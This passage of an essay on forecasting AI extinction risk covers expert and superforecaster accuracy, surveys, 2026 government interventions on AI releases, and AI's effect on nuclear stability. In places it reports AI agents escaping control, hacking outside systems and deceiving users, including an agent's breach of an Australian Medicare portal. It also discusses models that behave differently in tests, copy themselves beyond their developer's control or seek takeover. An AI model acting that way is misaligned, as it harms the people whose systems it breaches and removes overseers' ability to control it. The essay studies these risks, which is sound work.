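Soares and Carlsmith also argue about how closely the fourth and fifth premises depend on each other. Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so useful warnings would be rare. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was considering a change to his fifth premise. Soares adds that people would waste a warning anyway, as he thinks they wasted the one Covid gave them about dangerous research on viruses. Carlsmith responds by pointing to the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile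 Island. He thinks an AI that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb data centres. How capable an AI must be to do a given amount of damage is partly a technical question, but the rest of the disagreement is about recent history, and it is between an AI specialist and a philosopher.

A chain also leaves out every route to disaster that doesn't pass through its links. Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound for this reason, and he would add a percentage point or two for AI that seeks power in ways his premises don't cover. He leaves out people who use AI to do harm. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) likewise say in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the total risk is greater than their analysis suggests, because it covers only takeovers by AI, not accidents or deliberate misuse.

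To cover more than one route to extinction, a forecaster can estimate each route separately and add the probabilities, counting each disaster only once. For example, a 3% chance of extinction from AI takeover and a separate 1% chance from terrorists using AI to design a pathogen would total 4%. Adding routes like these usually makes the estimate depend more on other disciplines, because an AI specialist knows little about how many terrorists want to kill everyone or what they could obtain.

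Others object to treating catastrophe as the end of a chain of conditions. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which a catastrophe requires all six conditions to hold, with Soares's, in which any one of several failures is enough. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland, a forecaster and one of Carlsmith's reviewers, criticizes Carlsmith for asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which one has become very unlikely, which is harder. He thinks Carlsmith's framing leads people to underestimate the risk.

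Soares gives an example of the conditions survival might depend on: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Someone who finds both this and Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe plausible has made a mistake somewhere, since the chances of survival and catastrophe should add up to about 100%.

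But Soares's chain also leaves out routes to survival. His three conditions don't include a government shutting down a dangerous project, an attack failing, or an AI taking control and leaving people alive. Treating all three conditions as necessary assumes that humanity has no other way to survive an AI that pursues harmful ends, which amounts to setting the non-technical links close to 100%.

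## How well AI specialists forecast AI itself

Most people in this debate accept that AI specialists are the right judges of the technical links. Gold objected to an alignment researcher estimating the chance of extinction, but not to alignment researchers judging AI. The specialists' judgment is much easier to check on AI's capabilities than on its goals. Forecasters have made dated predictions about how capable AI will become, and some of those dates have passed, but almost nobody has made scorable predictions about whether AI will pursue harmful ends.

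There is reason for caution even about AI researchers' forecasts of AI capabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their report on the 2023 survey, that the respondents are experts in AI research but not in forecasting it.

### The 2022 forecasts, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September. They compared superforecasters with domain experts forecasting within their own field, who for AI questions were the AI specialists. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group assigned to four milestones that AI systems later reached.

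| Milestone | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams up to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How much this favours the AI specialists depends on how closely the four results are connected. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who misjudged the general pace would probably have missed them all. The Olympiad result alone favours the specialists by less than four to one. If the four results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would give about 0.2% for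 the specialists and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to one.

But across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The group medians were much more accurate than the individual forecasts, which is a reason to be wary of any one person's estimate, including Hubinger's.

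Specialists can also expect too much of their own technology. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both AI and carbon capture were more optimistic about progress than the superforecasters, but only AI happened to advance quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that optimists may be more likely to join a field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions the same possible bias in surveys of AI researchers.

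Forecasters had also underestimated AI before the XPT. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recalls an earlier round of forecasts on MATH and MMLU, in which the actual scores were near the top of the range forecasters had thought possible. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also expected lower scores.

### Accuracy and extinction estimates

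These results don't help us choose between the AI specialists' 3% for extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Nobody can score a forecast about extinction, but if the people who were most accurate about the period up to 2025 had mostly given high extinction estimates, that would be some reason to take high estimates more seriously. The institute looked for such a pattern by dividing the participants into four groups by accuracy and comparing their views on long-term risks. It found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant.

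So neither the superforecasters' general record nor the AI specialists' smaller error in forecasting the Olympiad result shows that one group's extinction estimate comes from better forecasters.

However, this is fairly weak evidence that the two skills are unrelated. How accurately someone forecasts the price of hydrogen may be a poor measure of how well they understand AI, so including such questions could have hidden a real connection. Scoring people only on the AI questions would be more relevant, but there are so few that luck would matter more.

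The two might also be unrelated because the milestones concern the first link, while much of the disagreement about extinction concerns the later ones. A forecaster who predicted the Olympiad result exactly could still expect governments to cope. The superforecasters' error about AI progress counts against their 0.38% estimate only to the extent that they gave a low figure because they expected slow progress. When asked in the follow-up survey to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, they still gave a median of only 1%.

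The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Every task, or every job

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey shows how much a specialist's answer can depend on the question. They asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

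Respondents' date for when machines could do every job is 69 years later than their date for every task, even though jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every one. Both questions were about what would be feasible, regardless of adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. The gap also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

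Another change in wording had a large effect. The researchers gave half the respondents a set of years and asked how likely the milestone was by each. They gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked by what year the milestone would reach each one. For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second.

Someone with a well-founded view of when such machines will arrive should give about the same date however the question is worded. These differences suggest that many respondents were making up an answer on the spot, which is understandable, since few AI researchers need to know the answer for their work. The inconsistency matters for an extinction estimate because the first link is more likely than not by 2100 according to the forecast about tasks, but less likely than not according to the one about jobs.

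The wording effects don't show whether the dates are too early or too late, but AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than the respondents expected. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude's proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, came only three years after the survey, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. In a 2025 LEAP survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter had put it at only 30%.

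Researchers in 2023 may have found it especially hard to imagine AI doing their own kind of work. When the survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named one in computing and mathematics. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

### Forecasts in 2026

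The LEAP panel's latest figures come from a survey run from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

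Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of such AI by 2039, though this is rough because the two figures are medians of separate answers. To reach Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, someone who accepted these figures and thought less capable AI could not cause extinction would have to believe that such AI would probably kill everyone soon after it arrived.

Hubinger could reply that the panel's dates are too late, and the panel's recent forecasts give him some support. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

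Experts did worse on an earlier forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the jump was smaller than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems and the leading earlier models had solved three between them.

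Over nine months, the experts on the LEAP panel raised the average level of technological importance they expected AI to reach by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. They now expect artificial general intelligence in 2047, slightly sooner than the experts do, and they expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, so this is not an exact reversal of the XPT result, but it is no longer safe to assume that generalists expect less of AI than experts do.

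Not all forecasters underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly with a few years' experience in AI or none. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that could do every task, and three-quarters gave a chance above 10% that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact on two of five tests of AI ability and far too low on only one, a cybersecurity test. But those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

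The same people did worse at predicting what happened outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Knowing how quickly AI was improving evidently wasn't enough to predict how much people would pay for it or worry about it.

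Forecasts based on past trends could fail badly if AI begins to speed up its own development, which was one of Hubinger's main reasons for concern. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks for ways to slow such development and concedes that how much it will accelerate is hard to predict. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in AI she is still surprised every few months, however often she updates her predictions.

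*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether and when AI could rapidly and repeatedly improve itself. But 20 of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, according to The Attack Surface, the interviewer's newsletter. Some of the academics qualified for the study because they had published on self-improving AI, so the group may take the idea more seriously than most researchers do.

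### What researchers can see of an AI's aims

Whether AI will pursue harmful ends is harder to forecast, because researchers have to infer a model's aims from its behaviour. Dawn Song, another signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, cites two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, which show that AI agents can find and exploit security flaws in real software. Those tests measure what an agent can do when asked. To learn whether it would attack a system unasked, researchers have to watch it in situations where it has other options.

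AI specialists have seen some worrying behaviour. Common Dreams' article on Coxon's resignation mentions accumulating reports of AI agents escaping human control, hacking into outside computer systems and deceiving users. Each incident shows that a model will act this way under some conditions, but the cause could be a lasting aim, a misunderstood instruction or a clumsy attempt to finish a task. AI specialists are better placed than anyone else to determine the cause.

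Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. If a model does nothing harmful in 10,000 tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful acts is below about 0.03% (three divided by the number of tests). If people use it a million times a day, it could still commit up to about 300 harmful acts daily. This limit also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, which may be false if it can tell the difference.

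Extinction estimates also depend on how models that don't exist yet will behave. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, so his estimate depends almost entirely on their successors. Paul Christiano seems to expect trouble sooner. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The two views are compatible if models are about to change quickly, but then tests on today's models are a poor guide.

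The theory that might fill this gap is undeveloped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* that researchers were only beginning to understand how to analyse even the simplest real decision-making systems, let alone machines that could design their successors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which quotes the passage, doubts that researchers understand the simplest systems much better now.

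There is also no track record to rely on. The closest example in Epoch AI's article is a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for "model autonomy" from low to medium in 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 65% chance, and it happened. But that rating concerns whether a model can do things like avoid being shut down, not whether it would try. Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates ranging from 0.1% to 90% on the difficulty of building AI that doesn't seek power, and nobody has yet been able to show which estimate was closest.

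### Researchers who study safety and those who don't

Most AI researchers don't work on this second link. In Grace's 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the survey's methods, reports that respondents who had thought about these effects a little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as respondents overall.

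People who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group. Grace uses this to show that worried people didn't produce the 5% by answering in greater numbers, and it answers that criticism well. But it also makes the figure better evidence of how common concern is among AI researchers than of how large the risk is. Grace similarly says that the answers disprove the idea that nobody in the field is worried, but should be treated as rough estimates.

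Surveys that ask what researchers worry about can give yet another impression. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) reports on a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and concludes that existential risk was not their main concern. A researcher can put the risk at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could support that policy without thinking extinction likely.

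Safety researchers know more than chip designers about how models misbehave and how tests can mislead, so their judgment about harmful outcomes deserves more weight. But many of them chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious, so a high average estimate among them partly reflects who joined the field. They could make their judgment easier to assess by predicting, before each new model is tested, how often it will deceive users or resist shutdown in a specified set of trials. After a few generations of models, others could see who had predicted well, at least for systems people can test.

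## Forecasting how governments and societies would respond

An extinction estimate depends partly on how governments would react to a dangerous AI. AI specialists get frequent chances to correct their own forecasts, because new models appear every few months, but nobody gets such chances with forecasts of government reactions. Suppose an AI agent causes a blackout that kills hundreds of people. Governments might ban systems like it, which could break the chain at the fourth link. Or each government might open an inquiry but let development continue in the meantime, for fear of losing ground to a rival.

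### What institutions would have to do

The response involves several steps, and different people study each one.

| Step | What it requires | Who studies it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that an AI has done something dangerous | Security researchers, auditors, AI specialists |
| Attribution | Investigators establish that an AI did it, and whether a person told it to | Digital forensics specialists, intelligence analysts, AI specialists |
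| Willingness to act | Leaders accept the cost of restricting AI | Political scientists, economists, historians |
| Ability to act | Governments have the legal powers and the practical means | Lawyers, scholars of public administration, engineers |
| International coordination | Rival countries restrict AI too, or at least don't exploit the pause | International relations scholars, arms control specialists |

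Governments can fail to detect AI incidents because of how a law was drafted. The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on the makers of AI systems, meaning products that people can use, and on the makers of the general-purpose models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines "serious incidents" only in terms of systems, because legislators added the rules on models later, after ChatGPT came out. If a model misbehaved before anyone had built a product on it, its developer might reasonably be unsure whether the Act required a report.

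A government's ability to restrict AI depends largely on law. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), an analysis of how the United States could restrict AI models and research, argues that Congress must grant the authority and that any agency using it would have to act quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to halt dangerous AI development, with verification as a key part because the two sides don't trust each other. Designing the checks takes people who understand chips and data centres, but forecasting whether either government would sign takes knowledge of diplomacy.

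If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, institutions would stop the AI only about a third of the time. That estimate may be too low, because a government could deal with an AI confined to its own territory without help from others, and institutions might get another chance after a failure. With three independent chances of one in three, they would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. But the chances probably wouldn't be independent, since the weak reporting rules that let one incident go unnoticed would still be there for the next.

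### Tetlock's experts

Researchers have spent decades testing whether political specialists can forecast political events. In the best-known study, Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock then waited to see what happened, and the project ran for almost 20 years.

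Tetlock scored the experts on calibration (whether things they called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time) and discrimination (whether they gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't). The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. They barely beat a "chimp", an imaginary forecaster who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did worse than a simple rule that recent trends would continue, and far worse than statistical models. They did no better on their own specialty than on other subjects. Tetlock wrote that beyond a minimum, knowledge of world politics "translates less into forecasting accuracy than it does into overconfidence", which Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2006) singles out as typical of the results.

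The study's fame tends to obscure its limits. The experts did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the questions were hard and the answers constrained, which made random guessing look better by ruling out absurd predictions, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Tetlock and colleagues add that the experts had little incentive to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers.

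A later tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011, did reward accuracy. Tetlock's team won, and its superforecasters kept their lead from one year to the next, so their success was not just luck. Some people can therefore forecast politics, at least over short periods. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A question about how governments will treat superintelligence in 2045 is very different from these.

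Dan Gardner and Tetlock give a reason for the short range in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). They imagine an Egyptian deciding whether to join a protest in Cairo in 2011. If few people go, the police may arrest and torture them, but if everyone goes, each person is safer, unless the size of the crowd frightens the government into ordering soldiers to fire. Each person's choice therefore depends on guesses about everyone else's. American intelligence analysts had often reported the discontent, but it had existed for years, and they couldn't say what would set it off. Governments deciding whether to restrict AI are in a similar position, because each gives up much less by adopting a ban if its rivals adopt one too.

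Tetlock also found that thinking through a political crisis in detail can inflate experts' probability estimates. Around the time of a referendum on whether Quebec should leave Canada, he asked some of his experts how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%. When he split the same question into more specific scenarios, with different election results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony, the probabilities added up to 158% on average. For the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were the better forecasters overall, the total was 209%. Imagining in detail how a government might fail makes that failure seem likelier, and the same is true of success. Anyone who lists many ways for institutions to fail and adds up their chances will therefore probably overestimate the total, which is the reverse of the multi-stage fallacy.

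### Social scientists in the pandemic

Tetlock mostly asked about single events. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a test of whether social scientists could forecast trends in their own subjects. In May 2020, 86 teams predicted up to 12 measures of American life for each month of the next year, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, polarization and racial bias. The organisers gave them 39 months of past data. For comparison, the organisers collected forecasts from 802 members of the public, who received the same data, and produced forecasts by three crude methods: the average of past values, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn at random from the past.

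The scientists significantly beat all three crude methods on only one of the 12 measures, and beat the public on four. In a second tournament that November, 120 teams had six more months of data and beat all three methods on five measures. But a straight-line projection predicted political polarization better than they did. Party support was among the hardest things to forecast in both tournaments, even though the polls behind it were some of the best data available. PsyPost reports that psychologists' predictions in a parallel study were also disappointing.

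Expertise did help a little. Teams with a member who had published on the subject were more accurate, and so were teams that had entered forecasting competitions before. About half the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and they did worse than those that used past data. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

Forecasts normally get less accurate further into the future, but in the first tournament the teams did worse on the first six months than on the last six. They had predicted values close to the latest figures, just as the pandemic was pushing many of the measures away from their usual levels. Among the teams that entered both tournaments, the extra data cut the error for the same six months by about a fifth. So the specialists did worst immediately after the shock and improved once they had seen how society was reacting. An AI disaster would also be a shock, and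 its first months might matter most.

### If nobody can forecast the link well

These results weaken the idea that an extinction estimate would be sound if each discipline supplied the probability for its own link. A political scientist's probability that governments would fail to stop an AI might be little better than an informed amateur's. The results also suggest that trespassing on this link is less harmful than Ballantyne's account implies. If experts forecast no better inside their specialty than outside it, an alignment researcher who follows the news closely may predict a government's next move about as well as a political scientist can. But that gives the researcher no reason to be confident, since the political scientist's forecasts may be poor too.

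It is sensible to use a wide range for the chance that institutions fail. If that range is 20% to 80%, and the other five links have a combined probability of 20%, the extinction estimate is between 4% and 16%. Neither profession has shown the skill to narrow it much. Where there are past cases, a simple rule based on them is a better starting point than an expert's hunch. There are hardly any for AI, but historians could count how often governments tightened the rules after disasters with other technologies, and how long it took.

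Political scientists, lawyers and historians still know many things an outsider would get wrong, such as which powers a government already has and which industries have weakened a law. In 80,000 Hours' interview *#15*, Tetlock objected to people who cited his book as a reason to ignore expert opinion on the consequences of Brexit, calling this a "somewhat dangerous misreading". Someone estimating the fourth link needs these experts to explain how a government works, even if they can't reliably predict what it will do.

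### What governments did in 2026

In the LEAP survey that closed on June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median forecast of a 50% chance by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

The experts don't seem to have thought that governments would wait for a disaster before restricting AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031, well below the 50% chance of a restriction by 2030.

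On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order didn't satisfy the terms of the LEAP question, because Anthropic had released the models three days earlier.

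A closer case came two weeks later, on June 26, when OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model only for customers the government had cleared. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. But according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive to warn him against releasing the model without approval. Whether this was a government restriction depends on how one interprets that call. If it was, it came much sooner than most of the panel expected, since a 25% chance by 2028 averages only 1% or 2% a month.

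Most of the forecasters' reasons also did not match what happened. Those who expected an early restriction cited EU powers due to take effect in August. Those who expected a late one argued that companies' own restraint would make state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it. The second group was partly right, since the first intervention came after release. But it came through export controls, from an administration that on its first day had scrapped a rule requiring companies to submit safety tests.

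The order shows that at least one government was willing to act against a leading AI company and able to do so within days. It is less reassuring about detection and attribution, because the warning came from another company. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, that other public models could do the same thing, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government also let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 more widely in July, after a Commerce Department centre had tested it.

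Even in June, the government's willingness to intervene was limited. An executive order that month asked companies to voluntarily let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the president put off signing it after industry objected. The criteria for release are also hard for outsiders to study. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, complained in September that almost nobody knew what was in them. Researchers can't learn to predict a regulator's decisions without knowing its criteria.

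On September 29, six leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The government was evidently willing to ask for these commitments, but how it responds if a company misses a deadline will be better evidence of whether it is willing to insist on them.

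The clearest evidence about detection comes from Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes the breach as one of two emblematic incidents of the year, along with a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents. The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a government that is willing to respond can lose three months if nobody tells it about an incident.

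### If it happens too fast

None of these cases tested institutions against an AI that was working against them. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day the order arrived because it controlled access to the model and chose to obey. The same order would not have stopped a model that had copied itself onto computers its developer didn't control.

Those who expect AI to reach decisive capability can go further and argue that institutions wouldn't matter at all, because the AI would win before governments could respond. That depends on whether, after the first visible sign of trouble, an AI could become unstoppable before people noticed the sign and did something effective. In 2026 the US government withdrew a model three days after its release, while Australia took about three months to learn that an agent had broken into one of its systems. Only the faster response would be useful if a takeover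 lasted a week, but even the slower one would leave time to act if it lasted two years.

Researchers can measure some of the factors that would affect a response. Companies could record when each incident began, when someone noticed it, when the company told the government, and when the government acted. Regulators could hold unannounced drills to time how long a company takes to find and shut down every copy of a model. AI specialists could track how much more capable each new internal model is than the last. If the steps are small, a weaker model is more likely to cause a visible accident before a more dangerous one exists, while a sudden jump might leave no warning. Biologists and engineers would have to estimate how long an AI would need to build weapons or factories.

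Rapid AI progress could also change the institutions themselves. The median LEAP expert gives about a 25% chance that, if AI advances quickly, two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. A government that relied on AI to watch its citizens would have a strong reason to keep the AI running.

An AI that waited before causing harm would give institutions plenty of time but no visible threat to respond to, so their response times would matter less than whether auditors could find the hidden danger. Researchers could test this by training a model to misbehave in rare situations and measuring how often auditors catch it without being told what to look for.

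## AI and the risk of nuclear war as strategic specialists judge it

AI could help start a war without pursuing any harmful goal, for instance by giving a frightened president bad advice in a crisis. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI that seeks power, so it leaves this route out. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if nobody gave it control of the weapons.

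In 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops for nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that the participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could make nuclear war more likely by 2040, but disagreed on how or why, even within the same profession. Small discussions like these show which dangers specialists took seriously, but not how likely the dangers are. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because they thought it would leave the world unrecognisable and either save or destroy humanity, so their conclusions concern AI that is powerful but still makes mistakes.

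### Hidden missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to strike back. A country that has just lost its airfields and missile silos can still retaliate if its submarines and mobile launchers survive, and they survive by hiding. If AI could find them by searching satellite images and sonar recordings, a rival might hope to destroy them all at once. A country that feared this would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, while it still could.

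The attacker would have to find nearly all of the submarines. Suppose a country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all ten is only about 35%. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99%, the chance of locating all ten rises to about 90%, so a modest improvement in an already good detector could change the strategic balance. Geist and Lohn add that such a system would be destabilising even if rivals merely believed it worked. They think a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does, presumably because the other side would still have time to act.

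At RAND's second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track these forces. Another group disagreed, including a prominent researcher on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes that another can't tell from the real thing. This group argued that most learning systems are inherently vulnerable to such fakes, so a country could use them to hide its launchers. The nuclear specialists may have trusted AI too much because they knew less about how it fails.

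Participants at the third workshop, mostly policy specialists, suggested attacking the sensors and communications networks instead. They reached no agreement on deception, possibly because most of them didn't know the techniques, according to Geist and Lohn. Machine learning experts can judge whether decoys can fool a detector, but it takes naval and intelligence specialists to judge whether the sensors cover enough of the ocean and whether a rival government believes they do.

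### Less time and false alarms

AI could also give leaders less time to decide. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that nuclear powers send each other in a crisis. Speed could also help, because a president who gets radar data ten minutes sooner could use that time to check it. But a rival who expects a surprise attack might respond by speeding up too.

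AI specialists can measure how quickly and reliably a system sorts radar signals, but they can't say whether a president would let it shorten the time taken to decide. The XPT's teams also disagreed about this. Leaders might even see an advantage in giving up control. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automating a nuclear threat can make it more credible, because people have less chance to back down.

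A faulty warning could cause a war that neither side wanted. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99% of the alarms on such days will be false. If the chance rises to one in a hundred on a day of severe crisis, about 99% of the alarms on such days will be correct. How much to trust an alarm therefore depends heavily on the political situation.

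Machine learning researchers can estimate the rate of false alarms, but only with simulated attacks, since nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Estimating the chance of a real attack requires people who follow the rival's politics and forces. Many of RAND's experts also worried that an enemy could hack an AI system, corrupt its training data or feed it misleading signals. AI specialists can study those weaknesses, but intelligence analysts would know more about who might exploit them.

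Outsiders may not know when a military starts to use AI in its nuclear command systems. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would put neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that this would be public by 2038. For China, the figure was 15%. These figures are low largely because adoption might stay secret. One forecaster thought American adoption 60% likely but gave only a 35% chance that it would become public, for a combined probability of 21%. The forecasters mostly expected limited uses, such as cleaning up noisy signals, with older systems alongside to check the results.

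### What would a machine advise?

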